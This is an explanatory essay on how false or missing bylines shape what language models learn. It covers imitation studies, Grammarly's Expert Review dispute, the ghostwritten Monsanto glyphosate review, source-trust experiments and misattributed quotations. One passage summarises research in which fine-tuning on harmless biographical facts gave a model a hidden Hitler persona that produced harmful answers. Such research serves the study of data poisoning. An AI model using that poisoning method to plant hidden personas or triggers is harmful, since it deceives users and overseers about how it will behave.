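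This choice is not the default for language models. They also associate Reagan's name with his presidential speeches, which a staff of speechwriters helped him prepare, and with a huge amount of commentary about him.

### Imitating a writer from a prompt

The simplest way to get an imitation is to name the writer in the prompt or paste in a few samples. Models seem to get facts about a person right much more easily than the person's style. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Behavior*, had four models reply to social-media comments as real influencers. A judging model with reference material about each influencer scored the replies separately for factual memory, speaking style and reactions, meaning how the person tends to respond to a type of situation, such as thanking a fan or rebuffing a hostile comment.

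With the simplest method, the four models averaged 96 for memory, 46 for style and 71 for reactions when they imitated the main influencer in the study. The researchers then extracted notes on all three from the influencer's past posts and replies, and gave the models the notes most relevant to each comment. The style score rose to 59 and the reactions score to 78, while memory stayed at 96. The memory scores may overstate how well the models did, because the judge deducted points for mistakes and short replies leave little room for factual errors. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with human raters' scores.

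The notes on reactions included a guess at the influencer's internal state, such as happiness or anger, based on public replies. If an assistant had written the replies, the method would have recorded the assistant's way of handling critics as the influencer's personality. Inferring Reagan's private reasoning from his radio addresses raises the same problem.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested style more directly. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was consistent across reviews and prompted six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate each reviewer from samples. Some prompts gave minimal instructions, and others explained which features of style to copy.

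The scoring used a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same writer end up close together. Real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, compared with 0.37 for reviews by different people. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.265 of the reviewer's own writing, the distance that best separated same-writer pairs from different-writer pairs.

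Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human writers reuse their own. For most models, the imitations clustered apart from the people they were supposed to resemble. Each model seemed to use the same characteristic words and phrases whoever it was imitating.

The consistency of the reviewer's samples was the most reliable predictor of success, so a speaker with several drafters is likely to be harder to imitate. A prompt that mixes scripts by Reagan and Hannaford gives the model a less consistent sample and would probably produce a weaker imitation of both.

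Other attempts have had mixed results. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that GPT-4o's imitations failed to evade established tests of authorship. But Gupta and Ishihara also cite an experiment in which more elaborate attempts with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time.

Famous people should be easier for a language model to imitate than Amazon reviewers, because its training data includes so much text by and about them. Studies have found that readers often can't tell such imitations from genuine text. But readers judge a fake Reagan speech against their own idea of Reagan, so an imitation of the stereotype could convince them even if its word frequencies match neither Reagan's writing nor his aides'.

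### Fine-tuning on an author's collected works

Fine-tuning works much better than prompting. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI models with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers compared one human passage with one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which. They chose the passage closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

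In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI passage to the human one.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
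| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because they divide the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. The ratio of 8.16 corresponds to MFA-trained readers choosing the fine-tuned AI for style 74% of the time. General readers chose it for style 80% of the time, though they often disagreed with one another about individual passages.

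Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's style for 29 of the 30 authors. How much an author had written made little difference. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports the same reversal among expert readers.

These tests compared the AI with other imitators, never with Atwood or Rushdie themselves. They show that readers found a fine-tuned model more convincing than a skilled human mimic, but not that the model matched the author's own habits at the level of detail that Airoldi and colleagues counted.

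Some of the writers in the study, including Han Kang, Annie Ernaux and Haruki Murakami, don't write in English. The researchers used English translations, with one translator per writer to keep the voice consistent. The model therefore learned Han Kang's voice from English sentences her translator composed, and the voice it learned was partly the translator's. The researchers did not try to separate the two, and readers who know these writers only in English might not want them to. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on everything Reagan delivered would learn his public voice, including what his aides contributed to it.

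A fine-tuned model can imitate a writer's voice from a very short prompt. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) fine-tuned models to write sentences in the style of Dickens, Austen, Twain and other novelists from a one-token prompt. A classifier trained on the novelists' real sentences detected their distinctive patterns in the output.

### A persona from biographical facts

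A model can also take on a persona without being fine-tuned on any of the person's writing. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details that all fit Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless by itself and true of many other people, and the training data never named Hitler. The model still adopted a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

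In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

The most likely explanation is that pretraining had already linked these facts to a character or a period, and fine-tuning made the model more likely to write from that point of view. Fine-tuning on details that fit Reagan, such as a career in film and two terms as governor of California, might have a similar effect. The persona would come from everything that pretraining had associated with him, including speeches by his staff and articles by his critics. Biographical facts alone wouldn't lead a model to favor his handwritten drafts over these other sources. But the Hitler experiment mainly tested the model's identity and values, so it doesn't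 show whose prose style a model adopts along with a persona.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments changed the bylines. To find out how a false byline affects a model's voice, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on the same texts, with the names swapped or removed in some versions. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

Some work comes close to testing what a model learns from false bylines. Stropkay and colleagues tested the misattributed *Oz* book, but they did not train a model on mislabelled books. The web-address experiments used random labels that belonged to nobody, rather than the name of another author.

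Reagan's broadcasts would suit a test of how author labels affect the voice a model adopts, because documents show who drafted 718 of them. Researchers could train one model on the scripts with Reagan's name on all of them, a second with the aides' names on the 39 scripts they drafted, and a third with no names. They could then ask each model to write as Reagan and count phrases such as "over and over" and "continuously". Existing models have already been trained on a lot of text about Reagan, so the researchers would have to use invented names or train small models from scratch. They would also need to add more text by the aides, such as Hannaford's columns, because 39 scripts are probably too few to change a voice much.

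The first model would very likely write more like the aides than the second would, because it would have learned their scripts as Reagan's own. The size of the difference is much harder to guess, as is whether a few prominent articles about the ghostwriting would reduce it.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

Reagan agreed to what his aides wrote for him, but Expert Review, a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly, put machine-written advice under the names of real people without their consent. Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, launched the feature in August 2025. The journalist Julia Angwin, whose name it used, describes how it worked in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against the company.

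Subscribers, who paid $12 a month, ran the tool on a draft. It displayed a message that it was finding experts to review the piece, then another that it was "applying ideas from" particular people, with a short biography of each. Brief comments appeared beside passages of the draft, each with an expert's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, labeled as "inspired" by that person, and the user could insert an example into the text. The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the journalist Kara Swisher. In *grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars*, a scholar who tried the tool also saw the names of several academics, including Kate Crawford and Helen Sword.

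Angwin found out from an article published on 9 March 2026 by the journalist Casey Newton, another of the "experts". She objected mainly that the company had sold a service using her name without asking her. She also objected that the tool gave advice she had never given and might disagree with, and that users could blame her if the advice turned out badly.

Unlike Reagan, Angwin had not approved the words put under her name, which included the comments "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake". Almost any editor might say these things, so her name gave them authority without adding much of her voice. Imitating her prose more closely would not have helped, because her published articles, usually edited by other people, show how she writes but not what she would tell a stranger about a draft. The tool's comments were therefore guesses at her private judgement, and the case for imitating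 a public voice is weakest there.

Superhuman first offered writers a way to opt out. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) noted that this did not help the dead, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan, or people who did not know the tool was using their names. On 11 March the company announced that it was disabling the feature, and Angwin filed her suit the same day on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool had used without consent. The suit relies mainly on New York and California laws against the commercial use of a person's name without permission. Schneider explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (2026) that this issue is separate from whether a company has copied someone's work.

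Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized in a post quoted in *The inadequacy of Grammarly's apology*. He said the suggestions came from publicly available information in other companies' language models, and he accepted as valid the experts' concern that the tool had misrepresented their voices. He promised that a redesigned version would let experts decide whether and how it represented them. But in a statement quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, he also said the legal claims had no merit and the company would fight them. About two weeks later, PR Daily's *The Scoop* reports, Mehrotra defended the idea behind the tool on a podcast hosted by Nilay Patel, one of the writers it had imitated.

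## A ghostwritten review of glyphosate: when a false byline lends authority

Grammarly used real people's names to give weight to machine-written advice, and a company can do something similar with a scientific paper. Readers usually trust a paper on a product's safety more if independent scientists wrote it than if the manufacturer did, so the manufacturer has a reason to write the paper and find scientists to sign it. One of the best-documented cases is a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by the American company Monsanto.

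The review appeared in April 2000 in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. Its credited authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use.

### The emails and the retraction

In 2017, a lawsuit over whether glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one about a planned paper with outside scientists. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) names the email's writer as Heydens. The writer suggested that Monsanto could save money by writing the paper itself, and the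 scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", as had happened with "Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000". Jacob (2025), in *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study*, describes another email in which a Monsanto scientist asked whether the team behind the 2000 review and a second study could have Roundup polo shirts as a thank-you.

These emails are strong evidence that Monsanto staff wrote much of the review, because they described it that way to each other in private. The emails don't show which of its 49 pages the company wrote.

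The journal left the paper in place for another eight years. In July 2025, Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that their complaint was the first he had received directly. He retracted the paper that November.

Van den Berg's main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being credited as co-authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed, and that the company may have made undisclosed payments to the authors. AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* quotes him as writing that it was unclear how far Monsanto's contributions had influenced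 the authors' conclusions.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" and named staff who gave scientific support. Monsanto maintains that this help did not amount to authorship. Bayer also cited a 2017 statement in which the European Food Safety Authority said its experts had known about the authors' links to Monsanto. The authority added that the two contested reviews it had considered were among about 700 references on mammalian toxicology.

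Some toxicologists want the journal to reinstate the paper. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, an editorial with 66 signatories, that van den Berg found no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have shared them, and that later reviews that included those studies reached similar conclusions.

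The editorial is right that the retraction is weak evidence about glyphosate itself. Van den Berg took no position on whether it causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while several regulators have concluded it is unlikely to cause cancer. But some of the editorial's supporting evidence raises the same questions about authorship. Helmut Greim, the lead author of one of the later reviews it cites, also signed the editorial. Heydens's email had suggested him as a possible name for the planned paper, though this does not show that he agreed to anything. Williams was the lead author of another cited review, and three of Williams's glyphosate papers received long corrections in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's role or their ties to it. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more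 papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that further inquiries were under way in June 2026.

### How far the review spread

Kaurov and Oreskes came to the review through a study of ghostwriting, and they traced the paper's later use in research, government documents and Wikipedia. They report in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that the review was in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations, and that the vast majority of the papers that cited it did not mention its origins. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations in one database, while Borgert and colleagues report more than 1,200.

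The policy documents that cited the review include some from public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand, and most of the documents also cited it without any caveat. When addressing whether glyphosate causes cancer, a 2011 Canadian Forest Service publication referred to the review and called such work by "highly qualified professional toxicologists and risk assessment specialists" the most credible source of information. It based that recommendation on who had written the review, which the byline misrepresented.

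On Wikipedia, several editors tried to add notes about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed them. Those who defended the citation argued that the paper had passed peer review and had not been retracted. It was retracted in November 2025.

The citation count shows how often the review's conclusion appears in text that a language model might learn from, usually with the three academics' names attached. It doesn't measure how much the review changed anyone's mind, since a regulator that read 700 references might have reached the same view without it.

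### Ghostwriting in medicine

Medical journals have had the same problem for decades. *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States* (Lacasse and Leo, 2010) defines medical ghostwriting as a drug company secretly writing an article that appears under the names of academic researchers. Lacasse and Leo checked the policies of 50 academic medical centres and found that only 10 explicitly prohibited it. One of their examples is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The ghostwritten article called the drug generally well tolerated and effective, although the trial had failed on all eight outcomes specified in its protocol. The ghostwriting in that case concealed a false conclusion, but nobody has established that this happened with the glyphosate review.

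Ghostwritten papers are much harder to count than policies, because the evidence usually comes from lawsuits. *Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, drew on 1,500 documents from one court case, which showed companies hiring writers to produce manuscripts. Ghostwritten papers that never become part of a lawsuit may look normal.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reserves authorship for people who contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or revise it, approve the final version and accept responsibility for it. Anyone who meets all four conditions should be named as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, treats ghost authorship as misconduct. Pielke stresses in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* that thanking the writer in the acknowledgements is no substitute for naming them as an author.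 If Monsanto's staff did draft the review, Bayer's defence fails under these rules.

### How much a false byline could add

Bayes' theorem gives a rough estimate of how much credibility a false byline adds to a claim. If a source endorses a true claim with probability *r* and a false one with probability 1 − *r*, its endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *r* / (1 − *r*).

Suppose independent toxicologists have an *r* of 0.9 and a manufacturer writing about its own product has an *r* of 0.6. A reader who starts at even odds should be 90% confident after a paper by the toxicologists, but 60% confident after one by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer wrote the paper and the toxicologists signed it, the false byline raises the reader's confidence by 30 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the size of the effect always depends on how much more the reader trusts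 the credited author than the actual writer.

Repeated citations can make the error worse. Suppose three later papers repeat the claim and rely only on the review. A reader who mistakes all four papers for independent evidence from reliable toxicologists will multiply the odds by 9 four times and reach 6,561 to 1, although the three later papers should barely change the odds. A model trained on hundreds of papers that cite the review could make the same mistake if it weighs claims by who makes them.

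### A model can learn which label to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first version 2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages, using facts about 4,000 famous people.

1. They gave most of the people a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote questions and answers that used only the alias. One answer might state that xyz was a queen.
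2. They wrote definitions that linked aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Definitions with the reliable tag named the right person, and those with the unreliable tag named the wrong one.
3. In the first stage, the model trained on the definitions and the questions as separate documents. It could predict the answers better if it used the definitions with the reliable tag.
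4. In the second stage, it trained on new definitions of new aliases, with no questions. Both tags now came before correct definitions, so the model had nothing to gain in this stage from treating them differently.
5. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new random tags. The tags had no prior meaning, so the model must have picked up the distinction in the first stage. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

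The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect grew as the tags matched accuracy more consistently. When the tags were usually but not always right, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag than on correct definitions with the usually unreliable one. This result is the closest parallel to the glyphosate review, because a trusted label made the model more likely to accept a false statement.

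When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, however, definitions with a completely new tag worked even better than those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. The effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the famous person's name came last in the definition. It first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size, so it may well be stronger in today's much larger models.

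An author's name or a journal's title could work like one of these tags if it appeared often enough with claims that the rest of the corpus supported. But real names are much less consistent than the tags, and most authors appear too rarely for a model to learn each one's track record. A journal, a university or the general format of a scientific paper is a more plausible label.

### Truthful writers as a group

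Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how a model might treat a source as truthful even if it has hardly encountered it. Accurate sources tend to share features, such as formal style and agreement with certain facts, so a model could learn a truthful persona that covers all of them and extend it to new texts that resemble them.

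Researchers first trained a probe on the internal states of Alpaca, an early assistant, as it processed questions that often attract false answers. Before Alpaca had written anything, the probe could predict to some extent whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100%) of about 65%. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 10%. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the model had probably shifted toward a generally truthful or untruthful manner of answering. Part of the gain may have come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct in this set of questions. On a second set of common misconceptions, truthful training raised the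 rate only from 54% to 59%.

To find out where such a persona might come from, the team trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for the "agent" that had produced it, and each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version of the data, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable overall.

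When the data contained a consistently truthful group, probes trained on half of the operators could predict whether the model would answer truthfully on the other half. The probes did worse without such a group. The team also introduced new agents whose equations covered only some of the operators. If the data contained a truthful group, the model generalized from each agent's record to operators on which it had no evidence about that agent, and was more likely to give true answers for agents that had been more truthful so far. Without a truthful group, the results varied widely.

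A ghostwritten review benefits from this kind of generalisation because it has nearly all the features of honest research, including technical language, references and a peer-reviewed journal. On this account, the byline is only one feature among many, which may be why *Believe It or Not* found that adding or removing famous experts hardly changed what a model believed. Krestnikov's more recent experiments suggest a related weakness. Small models did not favour the truth when the errors in their training data all followed one rule.

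### Changing only the name

Researchers have since tested trained models by showing them the same text attributed to different sources. These experiments measure how a name in the prompt affects a model's judgement, which is easier to test than the name's effect during training.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. The prompt gave no source in one condition, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, a person of a particular nationality, or an AI model.

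When the statements had no source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations, where Grok 2 dropped 14 points and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 3. In one case, DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The attribution therefore changed the standard used to judge the statement, so the score doesn't only measure the speaker's perceived credibility.

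Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found that the effect of a speaker's role depends on the claim. Six models rated obscure New Age statements that the prompt attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had rated the physicist as more credible, giving him an average of 4.34 out of 7 and the spiritual leader 3.69. The models mostly gave the spiritual leader higher ratings. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most of the models rated the physicist higher. A toxicology review with a toxicologist's name on it has the kind of match between speaker and subject that these models seem to rate highly.

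Guan also showed the models the track records of two invented villagers who had each forecast a river's level for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new river forecasts, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five also trusted that forecaster more about the natural causes of other local events, such as a summer fever, although the track records covered only river levels.

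An author's bad reputation may have a similar effect. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots that included papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with an exceptionally large number of retractions. The chatbots wrongly classified almost 18% of his valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of other authors' valid papers. They may have been reacting to his name, although his valid papers could also resemble his retracted ones in other ways.

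The experiments that added web addresses in pretraining mainly measured prediction and performance on standard tests. They did not test whether a model was more likely to treat a false claim as true when it came from an address where the text was usually accurate. Testing this would require a pretraining experiment in which the same false claims appeared under reliable and unreliable labels.

### Has the review misled chatbots?

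Names and labels can change how much a model trusts a text, both in small training experiments and in the prompts of finished models. The claim that ghostwritten papers have done this to the chatbots people use is an inference. VICE's *Study claiming this weedkiller is safe was just retracted 25 years later* asserts that ChatGPT and Gemini repeat the review's findings "like it's gospel", but cites no test. In an interview with AgFunderNews, Kaurov argues more carefully that models inherit Wikipedia's biases because they train on it, and that nobody knows how long they take to reflect changes to Wikipedia.

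Large models have very likely been trained on text that cites the review. But a chatbot that calls glyphosate safe may have learned this from regulators, from Bayer or from studies in which Monsanto had no part. Even if the review influenced the answer, its conclusion might have had the same effect under Monsanto's name. To isolate the effect of the byline, researchers could train copies of a model on the review and the papers citing it, with the academics' names in one version and Monsanto's in another. With much less computing, they could show a finished model a passage from the review under each set of names and ask how strongly the passage supports the claim that glyphosate is safe. However, if the model recognised the passage, its answer might draw on what it had learned about the scandal in training.

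### Whether a retraction helps

A model trained before November 2025 could not have learned of the retraction, but it could have learned of the ghostwriting from news reports published since 2017. Later models may also have trained on the retraction notice, though evidence from other retracted papers suggests that this will often make little difference.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention online. Each paper had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The best model identified 18% of the papers as retracted and the worst 12%, and their stated reasons were often wrong. All three identified 14 of the same papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had probably learned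 about the best-known cases from similar sources. They very rarely labelled a valid paper as retracted. Many of their wrong answers gave as the reason that the prompt did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were checking the prompt rather than drawing on their training.

Even a model that can identify a retracted paper may not take the retraction into account when assessing the paper's claims. *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, in The Scientist, describes an earlier study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether claims from retracted articles were true. Almost two-thirds of the time it replied that the claim was likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research, and it called a claim false only 1% of the time. Some of those answers may have been correct, since a paper can be retracted for reasons unrelated to its main claim.

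The retraction gives a model no reason to conclude that glyphosate causes cancer. It should reduce the review's weight in the earlier calculation from a factor of 9 to about 1.5, or to 1 if Monsanto's selection of the evidence made the review worthless. The model should then base its answer on other studies and stop presenting the review as the work of independent scientists.

A label on the paper itself works much better than a separate notice. Thelwall's larger set of articles included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models, given the full text, identified them as retracted in eight of nine cases. A chatbot with web search could catch the problem if it found the journal's current page. But after the retraction, AgFunderNews found that a quick Google search still returned an unmarked copy of the review on a US government health website. The hundreds of papers that cite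 the review haven't changed either, and a chatbot that retrieves one of them will usually find a reference to three academics with no warning.

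## Misattributed quotations: what models believe about who said what

Monsanto stood to gain from the false byline on the glyphosate review, but most misattributed quotations need no such motive. A writer sums up a famous person's view in a good sentence, other people copy it without its context, and eventually readers take it for the famous person's own words. One such sentence rarely affects whose voice a model adopts, but it does affect whom the model names when someone asks who said it.

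### Voltaire and Evelyn Beatrice Hall

In 1758 the French philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius published *De l'esprit* ("On the Mind"), which argued that selfishness and the passions drive everything people do. The authorities burned the book in public. Voltaire thought little of the book but objected to the burning. The English writer Evelyn Beatrice Hall told this story in *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906), under the pen name S. G. Tallentyre. She wrote, in quotation marks, "I disapprove of what you say, but I will defend to the death your ...", and added that this "was his attitude now", referring to Voltaire.

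Readers took the quotation marks to mean that the words were Voltaire's. In 1935 Hall wrote to the *New York Times* that she had never meant to imply that Voltaire used those words, and that she would be surprised if anyone found them in his works. Hobbs (2002), in *defend to the death your right to say it*, reproduces part of her letter in a list of answers for an internet forum on quotations. According to the quotations website WIST (2016), she later conceded that the marks should not have been there. The correction did not spread far. After Lord Simon quoted a version of the line in the House of Lords, a reader wrote to The Spectator (*What Voltaire Said*, 1951) to say that they had looked for it throughout Voltaire's works and had not found it.

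*Bartlett's Familiar Quotations*, a standard American reference work, then gave a false source for a similar line, in which Voltaire tells an abbé that he detests what the abbé writes but would give his life to let him go on writing. *Bartlett's* traced it to a letter of 6 February 1770, and Hobbs's forum answer accepted this as a "clear demonstration" that Voltaire had said nearly the same thing. Two days later another member, William Waterhouse, replied that he had checked the letter and the line was not in it. *Bartlett's* had relied on a 1963 collection by Norbert Guterman, which said only that the line came from Voltaire's correspondence and cited the 1770 letter for the quotation printed just before it. Fred Shapiro, who edited *The Yale Book of Quotations*, confirmed in the mailing-list thread *Locke's Harlem/big apple quote* (2009) that *Bartlett's* had misread Guterman.

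In *Voltaire and a famous misquotation (French version)*, O'Toole (2015) could trace the French text of the abbé line back only to 1950. The French "original" is therefore probably a reworking of Hall's English.

Voltaire did express a similar attitude in his *Philosophical Dictionary*, where he recalled that he had never approved of the errors in Helvétius's book but had taken the author's side when "absurd men" condemned him. Hall's summary of Voltaire's attitude is fair, but an accurate attribution would credit the words to her.

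### Chief Seattle and Ted Perry

Chief Seattle led the Duwamish and Suquamish peoples of Puget Sound in the 1850s. Environmentalists often quote a speech in which he supposedly said "The earth does not belong to man; man belongs to the earth". That line comes from *Chief Seattle's Speech* (1972), a script Ted Perry wrote for the film *Home*. The producers, a Southern Baptist broadcasting body, left Perry's name out of the credits.

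Perry borrowed from an older text, which had its own problems. The speech reached him in several stages:

| Date | Who | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1854 or 1855 | Chief Seattle | Spoke to the territorial governor in his own language |
| 1887 | Henry Smith, a doctor | Published an English version in a newspaper, more than 30 years later |
| 1932 | John Rich | Reprinted it in a pamphlet, apparently adding the ending "There is no death. Only a change of worlds" |
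| 1972 | Ted Perry | Wrote the environmental speech, reusing some of Smith's phrases |

Even Smith may have heard Seattle's speech only through two interpreters. According to American Heritage's *Chief Seattle Speaks to the Ages* (2026), one interpreter translated the speech into Chinook Jargon, a trade language of about 150 words, and a second translated parts of that into English. Smith's notes have never been found.

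In *Thus Spoke Chief Seattle*, Clark (1985), then on the staff of the US National Archives, reported on a search for the originals. By then Perry's text was circulating as a letter from Seattle to President Franklin Pierce. Neither the government's records nor Pierce's papers contained any trace of it. The letter's writer also complains about white men shooting buffalo from trains, but Seattle never left the land west of the Cascade Mountains and never saw a railway. Clark concluded that someone had made the letter up, although he did not know who. He gave Smith's version of the speech the old Scottish verdict of "Not proven".

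The official record of an 1855 treaty council preserves a few sentences by Seattle, in translation. He tells the governor "I look upon you as my father" and promises friendship. Clark found it hard to recognise this speaker in the defiant Seattle of the later texts, though the government officials who kept the record had reasons to make a chief sound agreeable.

Chief Seattle is a rare case in which misattributed text could shape how a model imitates someone, as well as which words it credits to him. Almost every long text attributed to him comes from Smith, Perry or someone who rewrote their versions. A model writing as Seattle has hardly any of his own words to imitate, and will very likely write in Perry's style.

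### How researchers trace a line, and why lines drift

Quotation researchers look for the earliest dated appearance of a line. They search digitised books and newspapers for several wordings, since lines change as people repeat them. They then check an image of the page or a physical copy, because databases sometimes give the wrong date. O'Toole could see only fragments of the 1950 book online, so he asked for help getting hold of it. If a reference work cites a source, researchers read that source, as Waterhouse did. They also look for details the supposed speaker could not have known, such as the buffalo and the train.

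This method can show that a line is older than people think, but it cannot prove that no earlier copy exists. Doubts can also be mistaken. Many people doubt that the line about absurdities and atrocities comes from Voltaire. The Cato Institute's *Anyone who can make you believe absurdities can make you commit atrocities* traces it to a loose translation of a sentence he published in 1765, which says that whoever has the right to make you absurd has the right to make you unjust.

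People tend to credit lines to famous names, partly because those names are easier to remember. A reader who half remembers a sentence from Hall's book about Voltaire will remember Voltaire sooner than S. G. Tallentyre, the pen name Hall used. A famous name also gives people more reason to repeat a line. Clark thought that Seattle's speech would lose its moral force if a frontier doctor had written it. People also judge an attribution by whether the line sounds like something the person would say. Hobbs jokes that "the correct misattribution is to Voltaire" for Hall's line, and notes that some people have credited it to Rousseau or Alexander Hamilton.

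Some of these errors do more harm than others. In 2015 the Australian politician Cory Bernardi tweeted a line, which he attributed to Voltaire, saying that you can find out who rules over you by asking whom you may not criticise. Asia Times' *Does it even matter who first said it* (2020) traces the line to a 1993 essay by Kevin Strom, an American neo-Nazi. Crediting Voltaire makes Strom's idea seem more respectable than it would under Strom's own name.

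Copying makes an error look well supported. Clark cites a 1975 article in the *Seattle Sunday Times* by Janice Drammayr, who traced the Seattle text back from one magazine to another, then to a local environmental group, and finally to the Seattle Public Library, where nobody knew anything about it. A language model trained on these copies has no simple way to detect that they come from one film script.

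### AttriBench: asking models for the author

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models name the right author of a quotation. Its benchmark, AttriBench, draws on a collection of 500,000 quotations in which 82% of the authors are White and 64% are men. White men are also the most famous group on average. Models do better with famous authors, so a simple comparison between groups would partly measure fame.

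To avoid this, the team measured each author's fame by the number of Google results for their name. They matched each Black woman in the collection, where possible, with a Black man, a White woman and a White man of similar fame, and took the same number of quotations from each of the four. This produced 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people. They built a second set of similar size by matching Asian, Black, Latino and White authors without regard to gender.

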